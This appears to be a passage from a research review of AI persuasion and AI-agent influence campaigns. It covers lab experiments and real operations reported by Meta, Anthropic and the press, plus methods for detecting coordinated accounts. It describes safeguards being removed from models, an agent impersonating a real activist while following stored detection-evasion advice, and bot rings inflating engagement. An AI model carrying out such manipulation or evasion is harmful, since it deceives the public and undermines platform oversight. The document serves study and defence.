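| Apparent number of speakers | One | One | Many |

A large effect from an open conversation therefore doesn't mean that a hashtag campaign would have one.

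### One conversation about one issue

AI can be very persuasive once somebody agrees to talk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by about 14 percentage points. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8 points and professional canvassers by 7, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

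The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims had larger effects, whether or not the claims were accurate. This is a correlation, and the limits also changed the length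 and timing of the messages, so the number of claims may not fully explain AI's advantage.

Short posts leave little room for this advantage. The restricted AI still moved opinion by roughly 10 points with messages of about 55 words, but it had about six turns to answer one person's objections. Once the USC operator bots knew who their teammates were, they sent most of their replies to one another.

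When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on attitudes, and neither they nor AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Conspiracy theories, corrections and sharing

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would spread false claims and whether people would believe them, neither of which the USC team tested. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

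In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The effects were almost the same with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9, so its safeguards did little to protect people. The experiments had no control group, but in similar earlier studies, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

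Corrections worked well. In a second conversation, participants learned that the model had misled them and read a rebuttal of its false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it about 6 points lower than at the start. However, the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had just read. People who encounter a covert campaign online are unlikely to get a correction like that.

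Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. Its case for the conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against them remained about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model failed to do so, often because it argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a fact-checker who examined each claim might find little to correct.

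The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it.

When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase quite reached statistical significance. With Gemini, the researchers found no reliable change. They report that arguing against the theories affected posts 28 times as much as arguing for them, but this ratio includes GPT-5.2's conversations, which had the opposite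 of the intended effect. Among conversations where the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three.

People in this experiment often came to believe a claim more strongly without becoming much more willing to post it. The USC researchers measured only what simulated users posted and re-shared, so the same measures could miss a change in belief on a platform with real people. But supporting a conspiracy theory in public can damage a person's reputation, and people may be much less reluctant to post the hashtag of a candidate they have come to like.

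### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers who pay people to discuss an issue don't have to win their attention first, as a propagandist does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they gave a randomly chosen group a version instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

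The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The effect of the covert arguments was statistically significant only on the researchers' combined scale of three questions, and only narrowly.

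The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, which it did in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered it. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, the relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

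Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving a covert argument had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while many people had seen the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among participants who had an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. Being in that group depended on people's own behaviour, so the figure is less reliable than the main results, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

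Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

An operator bot can post about its candidate all day without waiting for someone to mention the economy, so a hashtag campaign could reach people more often than the covert chatbot did, if the platform shows them its posts. But each post is about as brief as the chatbot's asides, and most readers won't reply to it. If such a campaign is much more persuasive than covert nudging, the most likely reason is that so many different accounts seem to agree.

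### When several voices agree

In the USC announcement, Ballon warns that networks of AI bots could make fringe views appear mainstream. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the researchers who warned of "synthetic consensus" in *Science* think that such faked agreement can also shift opinions and norms. This may happen because people want to fit in with a group, or because they treat its agreement as evidence that it is right. Treating agreement as evidence is reasonable when the members of a group formed their views independently, but ten accounts running on one model provide little more evidence than one account would.

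In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, keeping the arguments the same in every condition. Groups of agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, and participants reported more pressure to agree with them. Five agents had no more effect than three, and more people in the five-agent condition rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. With only about 30 people in each condition, the difference between three and five agents is uncertain.

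In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 participants each talked with three agents. In one condition all three agents opposed the participant, in another only one did, and in a third the agents switched to the opposing side one at a time. On factual questions, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. On questions of value, the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent.

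The largest differences are in absolute change, which counts a move away from the agents as much as a move towards them. When the researchers took direction into account, the coefficient for unanimous opposition narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Unanimous opponents also present more opposing arguments than a single dissenter does, so some of their effect may come from the extra arguments. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the content constant.

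Participants often said they suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view when the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted. The USC bots that planned together wrote very similar posts, so this is some evidence that those posts could put real readers off.

These experiments took place in group chats where participants apparently knew they were talking to AI. *Science by social media* instead tested the effect of readers' comments under blog posts about climate change. When the comments agreed with a post, people supported its argument more and thought that more of its other readers agreed with it. Across the whole sample, the comments had no direct effect on attitudes to human-caused global warming, but there was a small indirect effect. Hostile comments under a mainstream scientific post made people perceive less agreement with it, which lowered acceptance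 of global warming by an estimated 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Apparent agreement seems to change people's impression of what others think more easily than it changes their own opinion of the issue.

### Like counts and trending lists

A re-share ring also raises the numbers displayed beside a post. Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, showed 628 Americans an imitation news feed of 120 posts. Some participants saw no counts, while others saw randomly generated numbers of likes and shares. Higher numbers made people slightly more likely to share a post, and the effect was about the same for true and false news. People shared around 5% of the posts, and an increase of one unit on the researchers' scale of displayed shares raised that by 0.7 percentage points.

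A typical post in this experiment showed about 20 likes and one to four shares. Ten bots could add at most ten likes to a post, because each account can like it only once, but they could easily supply that many shares. A small ring of bots might therefore have some effect on people through share counts alone, even before any recommendation system responds to them.

Researchers disagree about whether showing engagement counts helps falsehoods spread. In *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (2020), players of a news literacy game shared more material from low-credibility sources, and checked it less, when the displayed counts were higher. Epstein and colleagues point out that the game had no condition without counts. In their own experiment, people who saw counts shared a better mix of true and false news than people who saw none. Both findings can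 be correct, since a high count makes a false post more attractive, but showing counts might still improve what people share overall.

Bots can also give sympathetic users attention to encourage them to post more. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this on 2,442 Reddit users. Some received a public award with a short message, either from an account that looked human or from one that identified itself as a bot. The awards didn't make people post more, and those that a bot presented as lottery prizes may have made them post less. Recipients replied much more often to the account that looked human, so a covert bot could be better at starting conversations than at getting people to post more.

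*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) measured how many extra tweets a campaign gains from other users when it gets a hashtag to trend. The researchers studied 418 hashtags from Turkey and 75 from India that organised groups had tried to push into Twitter's trending topics. In Turkey, attackers used hijacked accounts to post a hashtag and deleted the posts within seconds. In India, party volunteers copied prepared tweets at an agreed time. Since no outside event had made these hashtags popular, the researchers could remove the campaign's own tweets and estimate how many others appeared because the hashtag was trending.

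Appearing on the trending list increased new tweets with a hashtag by 60 to 130% within five minutes, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute. The list also brought hashtags to people who followed nobody using them. It may also have affected people who read it without posting, whom the researchers couldn't observe.

### Bots among real users

A different team at USC has tested AI bots on people, in a project separate from the 2026 simulation. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes demonstrations on a private server running Mastodon, a platform similar to Twitter. Students spent 20 minutes discussing an invented ballot measure, Proposition 86, typically with five bots and five members of the research team. The bots ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to repeat five specific falsehoods about the measure, for example that it would stop children under 13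 from using the internet.

The students mostly failed to identify the bots, which could defend their claims in long exchanges. Doshi and colleagues conclude that such bots "effectively persuade political opinions", but they do not report measuring opinions before and after the discussion. The groups were small, and the researchers had written the bots' talking points. The demonstrations are early evidence that AI bots could pass as people, but the researchers did not test whether bots could organise a campaign.

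A bot can still influence people after they discover it is a bot. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers placed a bot that argued for accurate beliefs in networks of people. About half of the participants in these networks later reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in the control group. They still moved towards its views, followed it, and tended to follow other people who agreed with it. People might therefore be easier to recruit as followers than the USC team's simulated users were, at least if the bot is telling the truth.

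Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their knowledge. The Decoder reports that their accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months in a forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The accounts received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta for an argument that has changed or seriously challenged their view. Because the accounts replied individually to people who had invited challenges, the experiment has more in common with an open conversation than with a hashtag campaign.

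The closest experiment to a hashtag campaign predates today's language models. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 39 automated Twitter accounts that had attracted about 25,000 followers. Emilio Ferrara, who also worked on the 2026 USC study, was one of the researchers. The bots introduced eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and #turkeyface. For each hashtag, every bot wrote two tweets, retweeted the first four tweets with the tag and then retweeted 15 more from accounts outside the team.

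The researchers wanted to know whether repetition alone makes people re-share something, or whether it matters how many accounts they see it from. If repetition alone matters, each exposure has the same chance ρ of success, and the probability that a person re-shares after *k* exposures is

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

It then makes no difference whether ten tweets come from one account or from ten. In the alternative model, the probability depends on the number of different accounts, κ:

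P = ρₗ + (ρₕ − ρₗ) / (1 + e^(−*w*(κ − κ₀)))

Here ρₗ and ρₕ are the lowest and highest probabilities, κ₀ is the number of accounts around which people start to respond, and *w* sets how sharply they respond. Suppose the probability can range from 0 to 10%, with κ₀ = 4 and *w* = 1.5. One account would then have a 0.1% chance of getting a re-share, four accounts a 5% chance, and eight accounts nearly 10%.

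The second model fitted the data much better, which is the best experimental reason to think that a team of bots can achieve more than one very active bot. It also suggests a use for re-share rings, because when Mønsted and colleagues' bots re-shared one another, a person who followed only one of them also saw tweets by the others. Feeds on the USC platform had room for so many posts that re-sharing could add little of this benefit.

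The result is limited evidence about political campaigns. Most of the hashtags were cheerful or public-spirited, and the researchers measured re-sharing, not belief. They also did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. People who follow back several unfamiliar accounts may be more willing to re-share in general, which would make the number of accounts look more important than it is.

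No published experiment appears to have exposed people to a self-directed team of AI bots promoting a political hashtag and measured both what those people shared and what they believed. Researchers could do this ethically on a closed platform with willing participants. Liu, Greene and colleagues (2021), in *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence*, built such a platform for 287 people. For five days, 200 of them tried to influence others on eight controversial subjects, while the other 87 read the posts and reported their opinions daily. A new experiment could use the same design with AI bots in place of the 200.

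Liu and colleagues also recorded every post shown to each person. People named the accounts whose posts received the most views as influential. Once the researchers accounted for views, the number of posts, comments and likes an account produced made no clear difference to whether people named it. Accounts may attract views because they are already influential, so this doesn't prove that views cause influence. A test of AI bots on people would still need the same complete record of what each person saw.

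## What has been found on real platforms

AI agents have already run fake accounts on live platforms, but far less is publicly known about how they worked than about how the USC bots did. The main report is *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, which Frenkel, Tan and Volz published in The New York Times on 18 September 2026. They report that groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify, then released hundreds of them on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts, posted false content about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

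US officials told the reporters that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence operation. In most cases, the people in charge had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer, republished version of the article, adds a comment from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who points out that a group can run an open model on its own hardware, where no AI company can shut it down.

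The officials spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the matter, and the article includes no prompts or activity logs. Readers therefore can't tell what "handled" involved, for example whether an agent chose its own targets or worked through a list somebody gave it.

The officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. They also called the campaigns crude.

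### IntelEye's version

Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, in 2023. According to a US security official, its agents created thousands of accounts on four platforms and joined discussions about Israel's coming elections, with some posts supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him.

Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, denies that the company runs influence campaigns. He told the Times that it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, The Jerusalem Post reports. IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had autonomous agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, control them. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

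The two versions conflict on where the accounts came from. If Sellek is right, people bought them, so the agents did not handle the campaign's first stage. But in both versions, agents ran accounts on real platforms during a real election debate, and a research purpose would have made no difference to the people who read the comments. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to inflame the argument. Sellek gave no figures to show the campaign's lack of success, and a company accused of manipulation has good reason to play down its results.

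### The Iranian accounts in Meta's records

The Iranian campaign's fake accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the first half of 2026, the only audience figure in the Times's report.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which came out three weeks before the article, almost certainly describes the same network. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran had set up to look like activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The report and the article describe the same themes, memes and tagging of journalists.

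In this case, Meta describes "operators" who produced and amplified content, "some of which was AI-generated", and does not mention agents. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Meta can see what an account does but not necessarily what software controls it, and US intelligence may have had other sources. The officials may also have overstated what the agents did. The Iranian network is a plausible example of an agent-run campaign, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it.

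The network had more than 2,500 followers per Instagram account, a respectable audience for so few accounts. Some of those followers may have been fake too, and people who follow a meme page may ignore its politics. Even so, unlike the USC bots, the network was good at winning followers.

### AI as a writer and as part of the machinery

The Times and The Jerusalem Post both quote Meta as saying that AI is now part of automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta's own wording is more cautious. The company wrote that recent developments "suggest" such a transition, and it ended the sentence with "per unit of output", so a campaign with twenty full-time staff would meet that description if its software posted a million comments.

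Meta found some use of generative AI in every network it describes, which it considers a real change from a year earlier. The uses and audiences vary widely.

| Network | Removed by Meta | Accounts that followed it | Use of AI in Meta's case description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the US | 35 accounts | 79,400 on Instagram | Some of the content |
| Israel, working for hire | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | 248,000 on Instagram, 32,500 on Facebook Pages | Automated comments |
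| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 111 accounts, 7 Pages | 77,200 on Instagram, 23,600 on Pages | Images and videos |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 14 accounts, 24 Pages | 5,400 on Instagram, 184,200 on Pages | None specified |
| Russia, behind a fake think tank | 15 accounts, 9 Pages | 200 on Instagram, 200 on Pages | Profile photos, videos of invented people, biographies, research articles |

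The fake think tank made the most elaborate use of AI and had almost no followers, despite spending about $6,400 on advertising. Meta found it with information from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank. The network in France and Spain spent $21,400 on advertising. It ran patriotic adverts without political content to build an audience, then put political posts into that audience's feeds. There is no sign in these five networks that more AI brings more followers, though five are too few to establish what makes a campaign grow.

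The Israeli network comes closest to the automation that the Times describes. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and political activists in countries including France, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's model to write relevant comments on the main accounts' posts, so that the posts would look popular and reach more people. The network's operators called this tactic "Mother-Child". Meta does not list Israel among the targets, so this probably isn't IntelEye's election project. It could be the work of the other Israeli company in the Times's article, though neither Meta nor the Times makes that connection.

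In this network, the model drafted the comments and software posted them, but people seem to have made the important decisions. They created brands for France's municipal elections and different messages for each region, and Meta reports no evidence that the model chose which accounts to support.

A re-share ring of AI-driven accounts was also operating on Twitter two years before the USC team simulated one. The fox8 botnet, which Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023, had more than a thousand fake accounts that used ChatGPT. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts also posted stolen pictures and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The USC simulation added a record of bots choosing whom to re-share. Yang and Menczer could observe only the resulting posts and links, which a simple script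 could also have arranged.

### Nine operations that used Claude

AI companies can see parts of a campaign that platforms can't, because the people planning it may type their plans into a chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations that used its model Claude. Anthropic rates the spread of most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Six.

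| Operation | Work done with Claude | Work that people did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | Supplied topics and talking points | Four |
| French advertising agency | Nearly 9,000 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Sold the service, set the format | Two |
| Turkish firm's platform, Malaysia | Voter targeting, software for about 1,000 fake accounts | Set targets for artificial views | Two |
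| Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Picked sources, edited, broadcast | Not given |
| Three Iranian institutions | Manuals, personas, campaign plans, articles | Directed and distributed the work | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, picture prompts | Wrote the program and its instructions | Three |
| Iranian opposition network | Conversations in a real activist's name, posts | Reviewed and approved content | Two |
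| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Chose the message and hashtags | One |
| Campaign for officials in the United Arab Emirates | Dossiers, reports, testimony for the UN | Set the doctrine, paid for about 300 accounts | Three |

In most of these operations, people who had already decided what to say used Claude to write, research or program. The Kenyan campaign's tactics were the closest to those in the USC experiment, since it pushed hashtags through posts meant to look spontaneous. It was also one of the least autonomous. One person gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time. That person also used this method to advertise shops.

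Anthropic describes the Bangladeshi operation as semi-autonomous. One man's program sent repeated requests to Claude, each of which produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. The operation could run with very little attention, but its steps were fixed. Claude didn't decide whether to publish, whom to answer or what to drop after a poor response. An agent in the USC team's sense might make all of those decisions. News reports often use "autonomy" to mean either running unattended or making decisions.

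Members of the Iranian opposition network, which Anthropic links to an exiled group called the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, shared an AI agent. Its long-term memory files held banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection, so it could keep producing content without someone directing each session. The agent also studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and held live political conversations in that person's name, apparently without the activist's contacts knowing. The network still had a committee that approved material and a chain of reviewers above the writers. Its members seem to have wanted the agent to do the work while they kept control of the message, which makes sense for a political organisation that one bad post could harm.

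Several of these operations coordinated through shared files. Anthropic notes that with a central set-up, the people producing content "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another". This resembles the USC team's Common Goal condition, in which bots shared an aim but had no list of teammates. Anthropic does not describe a team of agents agreeing on a plan among themselves in any of its nine cases.

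Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no engagement from real people. It reached its widest audiences through state media, including radio and television stations that already had listeners and viewers. The French agency distributed articles in about 20 languages through its fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 accounts that commented on them. Anthropic saw no sign that the articles spread beyond this network.

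The Breakout ratings describe where content appeared and are a poor guide to how many people saw it. The Bangladeshi videos are in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. Campaigns' own figures are even less reliable. The Turkish firm's dashboard showed millions of views or likes for one Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a company that sells influence has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

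### Two hundred thousand accounts and ninety posts

A takedown by X in August 2026 shows that a network's size can be a poor guide to its effect. X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which (0.1%) had posted about American data centres in a way that could manipulate the debate. The announcement named no accounts, but its screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction". Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for the hashtag in an archive of suspended accounts.

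Stan (2026) reports in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January. Many linked to local news about an electricity auction, and others included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich while families opened their bills. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement. Linvill called the affair a "non-story" and said no real humans had seen the posts.

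The data don't fully support that last statement. People can read a post without liking or sharing it, and 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200 that X counted. A search for one hashtag would also miss any posts that didn't use it. But new accounts that post twice and disappear are unlikely to have had many readers, and nobody has produced evidence that the other accounts had more. Far more people probably heard about the campaign from X, whose announcement received 3.2 million views, than from the bots.

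The USC bots never had to struggle for readers like this, because the simulated feeds had room for almost every new post.

### How much of a conversation a false story can take up

Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented news stories, had much more success. Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, studied it in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and explained their method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Over a year and a half, they followed 11 false stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One was that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York, and others involved a yacht, a Bugatti and a villa in Egypt.

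The researchers took advantage of the odd details. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and nobody could easily repeat it without using the word. They could therefore measure a story's share of the conversation as

share = posts that mention both Zelenskyy and the keyword / all posts that mention Zelenskyy

If 500,000 posts on X mentioned Zelenskyy in a week and 40,000 of them also mentioned Cartier, the share would be 8%, which was the average across the 11 stories in the week after each appeared. The share beforehand was close to zero, so the stories must have caused nearly all of the increase. The method needs only counts, which researchers can still get from X fairly easily, but Warren and Linvill also read a large sample of the posts to check for anything strange.

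Eight per cent is a large share for an invented story, and Linvill says that any marketing company would celebrate it. The stories' effect is still unclear. The figure counts posts that debunk the Cartier story as well as posts that spread it, just as the USC simulation counted mocking uses of the hashtag as adoption. Some people who repeated a story would otherwise have posted a different complaint about Zelenskyy that week, so the story changed the subject of their posts without adding hostility. The researchers also picked stories that were already well documented, and stories that fail completely are less likely to be documented, so the average for everything Storm-1516 tried may be well below 8%.

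People also searched for the stories on Google. A search is better evidence of a person's interest than a post, which may come from a fake account, but people search for stories they doubt as well as ones they believe.

According to Linvill, the campaign aims to change what people talk about, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Politicians may mistake a busy conversation for public opinion and respond to it. If that is right, the USC team's use of hashtag and re-share counts is easier to defend, because those counts are close to what some propagandists want. The USC hashtag made up a far larger share of posts than Storm-1516's 8%, but the USC total apparently included the bots' own posts.

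Storm-1516 owed its reach mainly to people. Its organisers placed each story online, then used social media influencers to introduce it to communities that already wanted to believe it. Members of those communities repeated it without necessarily knowing where it came from. AI can make the invented story cheaper to produce, but the campaign spread its stories through influencers' existing followers, which a new bot account doesn't have.

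### Real campaigns beside the simulation

| Campaign | Accounts | What people did while it ran | Main tactic | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC simulation | 10 | Nothing | Re-sharing teammates' posts | About one re-share per post from simulated users |
| Iranian accounts | 35 | Disputed | Memes, tagging journalists and politicians | 79,400 followers |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working | Little, by its own account | Comments on posts | "Not very successful" |
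| Israeli network for hire | 1,259 | Chose brands and messages | Automated comments under its main accounts' posts | 248,000 followers on Instagram |
| Storm-1516 | Not reported | Invented stories, used influencers | Stories aimed at sympathetic communities | 8% of posts about Zelenskyy |

Ten bots are a small team by these standards, but they made up one fifth of the simulated population, a share no real campaign could match across a whole platform. On a platform with 400 million human users, it would take 100 million bots. A campaign could reach that share much more easily in a narrow conversation. If hardly anyone is discussing an electricity auction, for example, ten accounts can write most of the posts about it. The USC results are probably a better guide to campaigns like that than to those around a national election.

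The tactics overlap less than the researchers' comparison with real operations suggests. Real networks do promote their own posts, but the larger ones in Meta's report do so to build up a few main accounts meant to attract the public. The USC bots had no main accounts. Real campaigns also seek out existing audiences by tagging journalists, posting in activist groups, commenting under the posts of genuine news outlets, buying advertising and using influencers. The USC bots proposed such outreach but mostly replied to one another.

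If Sellek's description is accurate, IntelEye is the closest match to the USC study in the role people played, because they supplied the accounts and the agents took over from there. The officials who spoke to the Times said that agents coordinated their own messaging, but the article doesn't explain how. The USC team's most distinctive claim, that bots coordinate almost as well with a list of teammates as with planning sessions, has not been tested on a live platform. A test would require two campaigns that differed only in this respect, and propagandists are unlikely to publish such a comparison.

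### Campaigns that nobody finds

These cases are all campaigns that somebody detected, and careless campaigns are probably easier to detect. If investigators found 80 of 100 careless campaigns and 10 of 100 careful ones, they might conclude that nearly all campaigns are careless, when only half are. The real detection rates are unknown. The undetected campaigns aren't necessarily successful, because many may go unnoticed for lack of an audience.

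Campaigns can also get low engagement because someone stops them early. X suspended the data-centre accounts after two or three posts, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they had built an audience. These campaigns might have achieved much more if nobody had intervened.

The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones, and it can see only the people who use Claude. It can't follow a campaign once the content leaves Claude, while Meta can see the accounts but not the instructions behind them. When a group runs a downloaded model on its own machines, AI companies have no record of its activity. The campaigns in the Times's article used such models, so AI companies' reports likely underrepresent the most autonomous campaigns. Most of the few available details about how IntelEye set up its agents come from Sellek, who had a reputation to defend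 and answered the reporters' questions. The state-backed groups in China and Iran have no similar reason to explain how theirs worked.

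## Whether such campaigns can be detected and stopped

Orlando and colleagues warn in their abstract that AI agents could make influence campaigns more "difficult to detect", and Luceri told Ballon that automated campaigns could be "much harder to detect". In their simulation, however, the operator bots' average co-retweet similarity was roughly three times that of the simulated users. Researchers already use this score to find coordinated accounts on real platforms.

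A moderator who reads posts one at a time may see nothing odd in bots that vary their wording, but the bots' choices of what to re-share provide separate evidence. In the same announcement, the researchers advise platforms to watch how accounts behave together, since the signs are "detectable even when the content itself looks organic". They don't report testing this advice on their own bots. A gap between two averages isn't enough to estimate how many bots a detector would catch, or how many ordinary users it would flag by mistake.

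### Linking accounts by what they share

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), which Menczer co-wrote, describes a standard version of the co-retweet method. As in the USC study, the researchers score each pair of accounts by how much their re-shares overlap, giving little weight to the most popular posts because sharing a viral post is no sign of coordination. They exclude accounts with fewer than ten re-shares and link only the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs. They then suspect accounts in densely linked clusters of coordinating.

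Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, and three of them, A, B and C, each re-shared three posts. A post's weight here is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that re-shared it.

| Post | Accounts that re-shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral video | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate's speech | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Candidate's slogan | 10 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
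| Candidate's poster | 10 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Football result | 10 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Cake recipe | 10 | 2 | No | No | Yes |

A and B share the speech and the video, so their cosine similarity is

(2² + 0.3²) / (2² + 2² + 0.3²) = 4.09 / 8.09 = 0.51

A and C share only the video, so their score is 0.09 / 8.09, or about 0.01. Without the weights, A would have scored 0.67 with B and 0.33 with C, making C look half as suspicious as B. With a threshold of 0.3, the method links A to B and leaves C unlinked.

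The calculation doesn't use the wording of any post. If A and B were bots that wrote about the speech in completely different words or in different languages, their score would still be 0.51. A detector that searches for copied text would miss them. The co-retweet method has a different limitation, since it finds only accounts that re-share the same things.

### Accuracy on older campaigns

Luceri and Ferrara had tested these methods on real data before the USC simulation. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues used 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had tied to state campaigns in six countries, and compared those accounts with ordinary users who had tweeted about the same topics. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with 0.5 equivalent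 to guessing.

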